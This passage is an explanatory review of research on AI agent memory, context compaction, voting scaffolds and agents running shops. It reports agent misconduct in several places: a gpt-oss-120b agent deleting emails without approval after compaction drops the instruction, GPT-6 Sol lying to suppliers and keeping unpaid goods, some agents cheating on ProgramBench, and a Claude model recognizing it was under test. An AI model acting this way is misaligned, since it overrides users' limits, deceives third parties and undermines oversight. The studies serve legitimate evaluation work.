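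| OpenAI's Codex, searching the raw records as files | 69.3% |
| Coding agent with added instructions and helper scripts | 72.5% |

An ordinary coding agent that searched unprocessed files therefore did better than systems designed for memory. Because the records stay complete, nobody has to guess in advance which details will matter. But the agent, Codex, was slower, taking about three minutes per question compared with roughly 26 seconds for the researchers' search method. That delay is acceptable once before a day's work, but not before each of 400 steps.

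In a separate pilot study, a Codex agent given only the relevant records answered 89.7% of questions correctly. That study left out questions with false premises, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that finding the right records is a large part of the remaining difficulty.

### What to write down

Keeping everything works less well when the agent has to manage the notes itself while doing another task. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines how well models choose what to keep.

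The researchers had Claude models play Pokémon Red, a video game in which the player explores a world and earns badges by defeating gym leaders. Each model had a folder where it could write and read notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports the results after about 10,000 steps:

| | Sonnet 3.7 | Fable 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
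| Characters of notes | nearly 1,000,000 | about 43,000 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for each battle, object or character. At four characters per token, its notes would come to nearly 250,000 tokens, more than its context window could hold. Many soon went out of date because the game kept changing, and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 kept ten files, or nine by some accounts, and mostly recorded what the screen didn't show, such as strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out. It didn't need to note how much money it had, because it could look that up at any time.

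The comparison can't establish that fewer notes led to more badges. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that it covers one game per model and that the developer is describing its own product. The models are also about 16 months apart, and Fable 5 is better at nearly everything, so it might have won four badges with Sonnet 3.7's notes, or with none. To separate the causes, Anthropic could have given each model the other's notes and repeated each combination many times.

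### Dreaming

An agent writes most of its notes during a session, when it may misunderstand what is happening. Anthropic addresses this with "dreaming", in which a model rereads its notes and session logs between sessions, corrects mistakes and reorganizes the notes. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) traces the idea to "sleep-time compute", a proposal by researchers at the company Letta and UC Berkeley to have models reorganize information while idle.

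The Decoder's *Claude's new dreaming feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes the version that customers can use. The software reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store without duplicate or outdated notes. The old store stays unchanged, so a customer can go back to it if the new one is worse.

Anthropic's main example comes from a later part of the Pokémon game, where the player has to cross a mountain from west to east through a cave. The player can jump down a ledge near the entrance but cannot climb it. A building where players heal their Pokémon is on the western side, but Claude had noted that it was on the eastern side, so whenever Claude left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed.

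With this note in its memory, Claude fell from the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City on the far side. The researchers then ran dreaming on the same folder. The model compared the note with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. Qubit reports that in the next run Claude went straight back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

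The case shows why an agent should keep its logs as well as its notes. Nothing in the note looked wrong, so a model that reread only its notes would probably have kept it. But this is one success that Anthropic chose to illustrate the method, and it doesn't show how often dreaming finds a mistake or how often it replaces a correct note with a wrong one.

A larger test used about 350,000 internal documents (roughly 420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic bought in May 2026. Claude built a wiki from them over repeated dreaming sessions, then used it to answer 25 questions. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, the score rose from 13% after two sessions to 48% after 128.

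IT之家 also reports that combining the wiki with a search tool raised the score from 54% to 61%. If search alone scored 54%, it beat the wiki alone, and adding the wiki gained less than two questions out of 25, which could easily be chance. The wiki did better in a test on company merger documents, with questions that required combining several sources. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) gives scores of 87% with the wiki and 73% with direct search.

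Dreaming might also help an orchestrator notice conflicts between subagents, such as the earlier mismatch between UTC and local time, because a process that reads both subagents' logs afterwards could connect the two facts. Anthropic's tests didn't cover this, and reading every subagent's log would take a lot of computation. The notes also have to stay short. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, reports that loading too many of them into a new session makes a model worse at following instructions, which is consistent with context rot.

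### Do better models keep better notes?

Anthropic's study used Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench), which tests whether a model can learn from its mistakes while answering a series of questions about a database. 杨 reports that Sonnet 4.6 only wrote down untested guesses about what had gone wrong. Opus 5 was the first model to think about why it had failed, test an idea and record a rule that worked. Its notes also included earlier answers and warnings about traps. When the researchers told models to record only their failures, memory helped them less.

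Memory made a large difference to the newest models' scores:

| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 |

Sonnet 5.5 with memory scored much higher than Opus 5.5 without it, so on this benchmark adding a memory store helped Sonnet more than switching to the larger model would have. But memory raised both models' scores by about 0.19, so these four scores don't show that a more capable model gets more out of its notes. The evidence for that comes mainly from what the older and newer models wrote.

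Garg and colleagues found that a stronger model hardly helped, which seems to contradict this. The reason is probably that they tested systems with a fixed procedure for storing and retrieving notes, where a better model can't choose to keep the original text or search again. In Anthropic's tests the model could organize its files freely, as could the coding agents that did best in Wu and colleagues' test. Better models will probably improve memory most where the scaffolding lets them manage it.

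Poor note-keeping does not look like a fixed limit, since better models and better scaffolding both reduce it. It is less clear whether the same is true of difficulty tracking facts that depend on each other. Fan and colleagues' method improved this tracking greatly but still gave the current answer only about a third of the time.

### Can notes replace learning?

Continual learning is the attempt to build models that keep learning after their initial training. The most ambitious version would change a model's weights as it works. This is expensive, and training on new material can damage what a model already knows, a problem researchers have long called catastrophic forgetting. A provider that serves thousands of companies from one set of weights would also have to keep each company's secrets separate.

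In 2026 the systems that companies use mostly avoid these problems by not changing the model's weights. Although the "CL" in CL-Bench stands for "continual learning", models in Anthropic's tests stored everything they learned in their notes. Wu and colleagues describe two systems that combine the two approaches, Memory-R1 and Mem-α, which use reinforcement learning to train a model to manage its memory. The model learns the general skill of keeping notes through changes to its weights, and stores facts about a particular job in the notes.

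Downes (2026), in *What is agent memory?*, argues that agent memory is very different from human memory. A person's brain never stops changing, so for people, in his words, "the model is the memory". Agent memory is closer to the sticky notes and alarm clocks that people use in addition to their own memory.

The objection also applies to the comparison with sleep. In people, the hippocampus records recent experiences and replays them during sleep and rest, which probably helps the neocortex absorb some of them as lasting knowledge. Dreaming imitates the replay but produces another set of files, which the model still has to read in each new session.

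How much this matters depends on what the agent needs to learn. A customer's refund or the rule for approving an invoice fits easily in a note. It is harder to write down how an experienced manager can tell that a project is in trouble when every report looks fine.

Wu and colleagues' pilot study hints at this difference. When the Codex agent had exactly the right records, it correctly answered 99% of questions about fixed features such as page layouts, and 82% of questions about how to carry out common tasks. It correctly answered only 52% of questions about "gotchas", the recurring problems that people learn to avoid through experience in a workplace. The gotcha questions also had a different format, a worker's message with a screenshot, which may explain some of the gap.

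Notes also have advantages over learning in the weights. A company can read an agent's notes and correct one in a minute, but it can't simply delete a bad habit that an employee has picked up over ten years.

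## Tests of scaffolding within a single long task

A single task can outgrow an agent's context window. The coding agent in the earlier example fills a million-token window in 398 steps, so a job of 4,000 steps would fill it about ten times. Developers respond by shortening the window's contents, splitting the work into small parts and checking each one, or keeping the state of the work in files that a fresh agent can continue from. Any of these might remove a limit or only replace it with another, such as the quality of a summary instead of the size of the window.

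### Working from a summary

Compaction begins with a request for a summary. In *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents that use compaction, the software pauses the task and tells the model to write a handoff summary for another agent, covering progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. The new window starts with the original task, the summary, and the latest action with its result. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the request that Codex uses, which is nearly the same but also mentions user preferences. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent software usually compacts well before the window is full, so that it does so before context rot sets in.

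Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how much this reduces performance. They used the same scaffold throughout, the open-source coding agent OpenCode, and changed only when and how it compacted its context. The agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers (PaperBench), rebuild a program they could run but not read (ProgramBench), or improve a small language model within ten hours (PostTrainBench).

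When the software compacted the context at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run on average. At 380,000 tokens, no model averaged more than two. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, didn't measurably change with the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

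None of the four alternatives outperformed an ordinary summary, and some did much worse with particular models. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43 on PaperBench and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to 0.18, but the change in Opus 4.6's score was within the margin of error. A developer can't assume that a method that works with one model will work with another.

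The study covered only three of PaperBench's papers, with two runs for each setting, and the scores leave out runs that produced no valid submission, so it could have missed a small loss. Salle and colleagues also argue that compaction is less likely to cause problems on these tasks because the goal never changes and the agent's progress is saved on disk. An agent that forgets which functions it has written can check the folder. This may explain why compaction did so little harm here, while a shortened history hurt the models in Mittal's experiment.

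Developers know that compaction has drawbacks. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex displays a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes coding agents that spend extra time and tokens rediscovering what a summary left out.

Compaction can also fail without anyone noticing at first. Yang, Shi and colleagues (*T1*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to work in a Linux terminal. In one training campaign, the software requested summaries of a length that didn't match the space it allowed, and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The software then fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limits.

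The campaign kept producing runs and rewards. Longer runs can also mean that agents are doing more useful work, or padding their work to earn more reward. A developer who saw only the number of turns might have added a penalty for length, which wouldn't have fixed the memory failure. The fault was in a setting, so it isn't evidence of a lasting limit on agents.

### Instructions that disappear

ProgramBench has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules appear only in the first message, and OpenCode's summary replaces that message. Salle and colleagues counted how many of the rules each summary omitted.

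| Summary | Rules missing, out of 3 |
|---|---:|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

The software's instructions had explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Once a summary leaves out a rule, later summaries omit it too, because each one draws on the previous one. This resembles the control loss in Williamson's model of a chain of command. However, later summaries lost a smaller share of the remaining rules, on average, than the first did. At the first summary's rate, 2.92 rules would have been gone by the tenth summary instead of 1.93.

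The slower loss probably reflects large differences between models. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's left out 1.76 and Opus 4.6's left out 0.51. These differences may also exaggerate the rise in the table, if the models that compacted most often also dropped the most rules.

Some agents did cheat, but in these runs the cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Lost in Context Compaction* that losing an instruction changes what an agent does. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't approve any deletions, and it deleted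 emails in 30 of the sessions.

The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, with the same summaries and mailboxes, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore caused many of the deletions, but having it in the window didn't prevent all of them.

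In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into existing conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Salle and colleagues found a figure of 81% for 269 instructions that users gave in real coding sessions. The gap may be partly because Wang and colleagues' conversations had developed without the inserted instructions. But when they tested 126 instructions that were already present in records of coding work, no method kept more than 28.6%. A more important reason for the gap is probably that Wang and colleagues used mostly small, open models.

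The 81% is also less reassuring than it looks, because the losses were concentrated in instructions about how to work and what to leave alone. Summaries lost 36% and 37% of these, respectively, but only 6% of the users' descriptions of what to build. A summary is therefore more likely to omit "don't touch the payments table" than "build an export page". Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibition.

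Wang and colleagues' remedy is a small model that reads only the user's messages and keeps a separate list of standing instructions, which the software attaches to every summary. The list retained 90–95% of the instructions. In a test where the agent chose between two actions, it followed the instruction about 54% of the time with the summary alone, which is little better than guessing, and 93–96% of the time with the list added. Keeping the original task word for word, as *RECAP* does, protects the first instructions but not those that a user adds later.

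Much of this loss therefore comes from the scaffold and isn't a cap on what agents can direct. An orchestrator that runs for days would still need a way to remove instructions the user has withdrawn and make sure the rest reach its subagents.

### Folding finished work

Ordinary compaction happens whenever the window reaches a set size, even if the agent is in the middle of a difficult step. Context-Folding, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets the agent organize its own history. As Albayaydh and colleagues describe it, the agent opens a branch for a subtask and collapses the branch into a short summary when the subtask is done.

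The saving can be very large. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to find the cause of a bug, at 2,500 tokens per step. The branch uses 50,000 tokens, but its conclusion might fit in 500. If every subtask were like this, a million-token window would hold the results of about 1,990 subtasks, or nearly 40,000 steps, compared with 398 steps if each were kept in full.

Folding also happens at a better time, when it is clear what the agent was looking for and whether it found it. But the agent can't predict what a later subtask will need. If it came across a fact unrelated to the bug, such as that the billing code expects local time, that fact will probably be lost when the branch is folded.

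Salle and colleagues report that Context-Folding outperformed summary-based methods, but the tasks supplied the long text at the start. In a long project, an agent produces most of the text itself, and much of it concerns decisions that the agent can't look up anywhere else.

### Leaving the text outside the window

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that stores a long text as a variable in a Python session, so the whole text never enters the main model's context window. The main model receives only the text's length, its beginning and instructions for accessing it. It then writes code to search the text or split it into pieces. The code can call another model on each piece, in a loop if necessary, and save the answers in new variables. To classify 5,000 customer comments, for example, the main model could write a short loop that sends them to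 another model 50 at a time, then count the labels without reading the comments itself.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with other ways of using GPT-5. The table gives scores out of 100. "One level" means the main model can call ordinary models, and "three levels" means the models it calls can also make their own calls.

| Task and length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | Coding agent, text in a file | Recursive, one level | Recursive, three levels |
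|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions about code (23,000–4.2 million) | 24.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions over 1,000 documents (6–11 million) | 0.0 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Labeling and counting entries (131,000) | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Comparing pairs of entries (32,000) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, an ordinary coding agent did about as well as the recursive model once the text was in a file. Most of that gain therefore came from keeping the text outside the window, not from recursion. The compaction results may also be too low, since those summaries came from GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model used to save money.

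Recursion made the biggest difference in the last row. The texts in that row had only 32,000 tokens and GPT-5 could take in 272,000, so window size wasn't the problem. A list of 500 entries contains 124,750 pairs, far too many for a model to work through one by one in a single reply, but a short program can loop over all of them.

This nearly removes a limit on what one agent can read, but it also creates new ways to fail. Qwen3-Coder, which is weaker at programming, often made syntax errors, and its score on the labeling task fell from 48 with one level of calls to 32 with three. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, long delays and very high token use. Average costs with GPT-5 were moderate, at $0.33 per pair-comparison question with one level of calls, compared with $0.16 for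 GPT-5 alone, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer cost far more.

Reading a long text is also easier to organize than running a long project, because the documents stay the same while the program searches them, whereas each step an agent takes in a project changes the situation.

### Voting on a million steps

An agent still makes mistakes when its context window is better managed. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that addresses these mistakes by giving each step to several fresh model calls and choosing an answer by vote.

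The test used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier research, leading models given the whole puzzle solved it reliably only with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves.

In MAKER, each call receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns one move and the resulting position. The software keeps collecting answers until one leads every other by *k* votes. With *k* = 3, the step is settled if the first three answers match, or if one wrong answer is followed by four right ones.

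If each call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

At *p* = 0.99, the odds that a single answer is right are 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of *k* votes raises them to 99ᵏ to 1.

| Lead required | Wrong decisions at *p* = 0.99 | Chance of a perfect run at *p* = 0.99 | Chance of a perfect run at *p* = 0.999 |
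|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% | over 99.9% |

Under the earlier error formulas, voting is a very effective form of recovery because it removes nearly all mistakes before they do harm. It also needs few calls, about 4.1 per step for a lead of four votes at *p* = 0.99. Raising the lead by one vote allows a task about 99 times as long at the same chance of success.

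Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model with an error rate of about one in a thousand. They required a lead of three and discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model's output had become confused. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

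The small steps are essential. If each call made 1,000 moves, and two calls counted as agreeing only when every move matched, correct answers would be so rare that the whole task would cost about 23,000 times as much at *p* = 0.99. Small steps also keep old mistakes and irrelevant text out of each call's window. The error rate per step stayed about the same as the researchers added disks.

### What voting can't fix

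Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. Suppose that on one step in 100,000, the model picks a particular wrong move 60% of the time and the right move 40% of the time. A million-step task would contain about ten such steps. On each of them, the right move would win 23% of the time if winning required a lead of three votes, but only 2% of the time if it required a lead of ten. Collecting more votes to reach a larger lead would therefore make the result worse on these steps.

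Errors in the Hanoi task seem to have been largely independent. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. That sample could easily have missed a problem affecting one step in 20,000. The full run, which had no errors, is stronger evidence, because a few such steps would probably have ruined it. One step needed 18 rounds of voting, however, so some steps were much harder than average.

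Errors are less likely to be independent when they come from missing information. If nobody has told the agents what "the usual discount" is, a hundred copies of a model may agree on the same wrong figure. The same can happen when a request is misread, since every voter starts from the same misreading.

Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. They say they were testing execution, and that finding good ways to divide a task automatically is still an open problem. An agent asked to find out why sales fell in March has no list of correct steps to follow. Voting on a paragraph is also hard, because two good paragraphs rarely match word for word. A second model could judge whether they mean the same thing, but its errors would matter too.

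On less structured tasks, extra attempts have been much less useful. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results, partly because the agents couldn't tell which attempts had succeeded. MAKER avoids this problem by comparing tiny answers that either match or don't. Its result shows that compounding errors don't limit tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show how much real work can take this form.

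### Handing over with files and tests

In posts from November 2025 and March 2026 on harnesses for long-running agents, Anthropic described a looser arrangement for work that doesn't divide as neatly. It relies on progress files, tests and a separate evaluator.

Suppose agents are building a booking website over many context windows. The next agent reads in the progress file that the calendar works and the payment page doesn't. It can run a test to check whether the calendar still works after the latest change, instead of trusting the file. The evaluator, which didn't write the code, tries the site and reports problems before the work continues.

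Other research supports parts of this design. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, early compaction didn't hurt GPT-5.3-Codex on ProgramBench, where almost everything the agent needs is in its files. But when they saved the entire old context to disk and told the agent where to find it, the model's PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A short list of finished and unfinished parts may help more than a complete record that the agent has to search.

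The case for outside checks is also good. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark that asks for trip plans meeting many conditions, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time. Albayaydh and colleagues report that stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and that the best combination of reasoning models with formal verifiers and critics reached about 65%.

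Many goals, however, are harder to verify than a travel budget. Tests cover only what someone thought to test. A program copied from the original would pass every ProgramBench test of its behavior, even though the rules forbid copying. These methods therefore move some of the difficulty from doing the work to specifying it well enough for someone else to check.

### Whether better models will make scaffolding unnecessary

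Meyerson and colleagues present division and voting as an alternative to relying on ever better models. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, also expects scaffolding to last. He argues that giving clear, consistent instructions will stay difficult however capable models become, since even intelligent people struggle to explain things to each other. Breunig is editing a handbook on context engineering, so he has a stake in the field's future.

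Long contexts have problems of their own, which counts against the opposing view that scaffolding is a stopgap. Breunig recalls that in late 2024 many people hoped larger windows would make it unnecessary to choose what a model sees. Windows then grew to a million tokens, but the models still made mistakes with long contexts. In one of his examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing one of the original Pokémon games and spent many hours looking for tea to give a guard, an item the player needs only in a 2004 remake.

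Some evidence favors the stopgap view. GPT-5.4 showed no measurable loss after 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline after about eight. Opus 4.6 kept far more of the rules than either. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, in which case compaction will matter less as models improve, but they can't rule out that models with million-token windows had more training on continuing from summaries.

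Comparisons of the same model with and without scaffolding give mixed results. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other.

| | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive scaffold | Recursive scaffold with hints on dividing the problem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All problems | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
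| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |

The scaffold greatly improved scores in chess and logic, where running code probably helped. In mathematics and computer science, it lowered scores sharply until the researchers added hints about how to divide the work, so part of the final gain came from human guidance. A better model might not need the hints, but it could still benefit from running code.

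Training can also move a skill from the scaffold into the model. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of recursive problem solving, and its scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28%. Salle and colleagues report that the company Cursor includes summarizing when it trains its coding model, Composer. Such training makes a model better at using its scaffold, which still has to store the text, run the code and start the other calls.

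The parts of a scaffold that make up for poor judgment, such as detailed advice on what to put in a summary, are therefore the most likely to become unnecessary. Even with a better model, a program still has to be run to find out whether it works. Cost may also keep some scaffolding in use. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that even an error-free reasoning model would have cost more over a million steps than GPT-4.1 mini with voting, because each call cost much more.

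## Observed cases of agents running businesses and directing other agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the task and often supplied the steps. A manager has to decide what needs doing, get other people to do it and notice when it goes wrong, often for months at a time. Several groups have given agents jobs like this, first in simulations and then in real shops. Software companies have also had agents direct large numbers of other agents.

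### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers, orders products by email and sets prices. It can't reach the machine itself, so it gives written instructions to a subagent that stocks the shelves and collects the cash.

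Each of these jobs is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and has three memory stores for anything older.

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with cash and stock worth $2,218 on average over five runs. The one person who tried the task worked for five hours and ended with $844. But Sonnet's worst run made no sales and ended with $476, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

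The failures usually began when the agent told its subagent to restock on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email. If the goods weren't delivered until later that day, the subagent reported an error. A person could have waited a few hours and tried again. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead announced that the business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began writing its tool requests in the wrong format and couldn't use any tools for about 1,300 messages.

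Sonnet often asked the subagent what it had done, while other models generally assigned it a job and didn't follow up.

### Did full windows cause the failures?

For each of nine models, Backlund and Petersson compared the day its 30,000-token context window filled up and the day it stopped making sales. Seven of the models stopped after the window was full, and Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after that point. The correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. They conclude that growing input can't be the only reason for the failures.

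The correlation is weak evidence for this because it depends on one model. It rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose average and worst results are identical, which suggests that they come from a single run. But the higher figure doesn't show that full windows cause failures either, because a model that does little each day takes more days to fill its window and probably also more days to fail.

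A delay of 51 days doesn't rule out forgetting, because the agent loses old messages only once the window is full, and any harm would come later. The logs are better evidence of the cause, because they show the trouble starting with a misunderstood delivery. A larger window probably wouldn't have helped much, since GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 10,000.

### A full year with current models

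Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version that lasts a simulated year. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, deliveries come late, and customers demand refunds. The table shows average final balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Multiple of the $500 start | Average balance after one year |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 times | $15,515 |
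| GPT-6 Sol | 29 times | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 times | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 times | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 times | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11 times | $5,422 |

In the 2025 test, every model used its tools less as the run went on. The best models on this benchmark now use them at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse, even though a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. They also do well because they find cheaper suppliers and bargain harder.

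The agents may still be far from the best possible result. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, four times Astra's balance. Because the estimate assumes a good strategy, it doesn't show how an ordinary shopkeeper would do.

The scores also reflect more than how well a model keeps track of the business. GPT-6 Sol raised its balance partly by lying to suppliers and keeping goods it hadn't paid for, which few owners would want. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognized the test, recalled details from the paper about it and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trick. It also missed wholesale prices by placing small orders. Its low rank may be due more to suspicion than to losing track of the business.

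Agents do worse when the results of their decisions take longer to appear. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and decides on prices, advertising, research and customer support. The company pays its costs immediately, but the effects of a bad decision may not appear until customers leave weeks later. The agent has to infer customer satisfaction from complaints and cancellations. Most models went bankrupt, and a simple set of fixed rules that used no AI beat nearly all of them.

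### A real shop with an AI supervisor

Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and additional shops in New York and London. Claudius also got a supervisor, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Weeks with a loss became rare.

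The supervisor, Cash, probably deserves little of the credit. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved roughly 89% of them. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. When an employee offered to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

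Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. In its view, Cash's supervision helped less than a fixed procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before making an offer. An agent that designed merchandise was also useful, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

These are impressions from one project. Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and organization over the same period, so it can't say how much each change contributed. People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and helped when the agents got into trouble with customers.

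A shopkeeping agent and a CEO agent did badly with customers who were trying to break the system. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel* reports that the two agents started with $1,000 in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom and ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

### An agent with human employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a lease at $7,500 a month, and told it to run the business and manage its human staff.

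Luna directs only three people, a very small team for a human manager, but it has still lost track of them. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then failed to apply it, while one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. After several months, Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own policies and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the employee, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision.

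The policy was presumably in the memory store all along, but Luna hadn't looked for it. A weekly reminder to check attendance against the policy might have been enough.

Better memory wouldn't have fixed everything, though. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that in another incident, in July, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue". Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a *New York Times* report, adds that Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. One of Luna's employees told the *Times*, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Anthropic suspected that similar behavior in Project Vend came from training the agents to be helpful, which seemed to make them act like a friend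 who wants to be nice.

According to NDTV, Luna's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, a loss slightly larger than five months' rent. Many new shops with human managers also lose money at first, so the loss alone doesn't show that Luna is a poor manager. The attendance problem is better evidence of poor management, because Luna failed to apply its own rule.

### Starting a business from nothing

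Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives agents more freedom, since they also choose what to sell. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. They could create subagents, but nobody was allowed to help them.

All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. The test had no human comparison and lasted only 77 hours, and most people who started a company would also be losing money that early.

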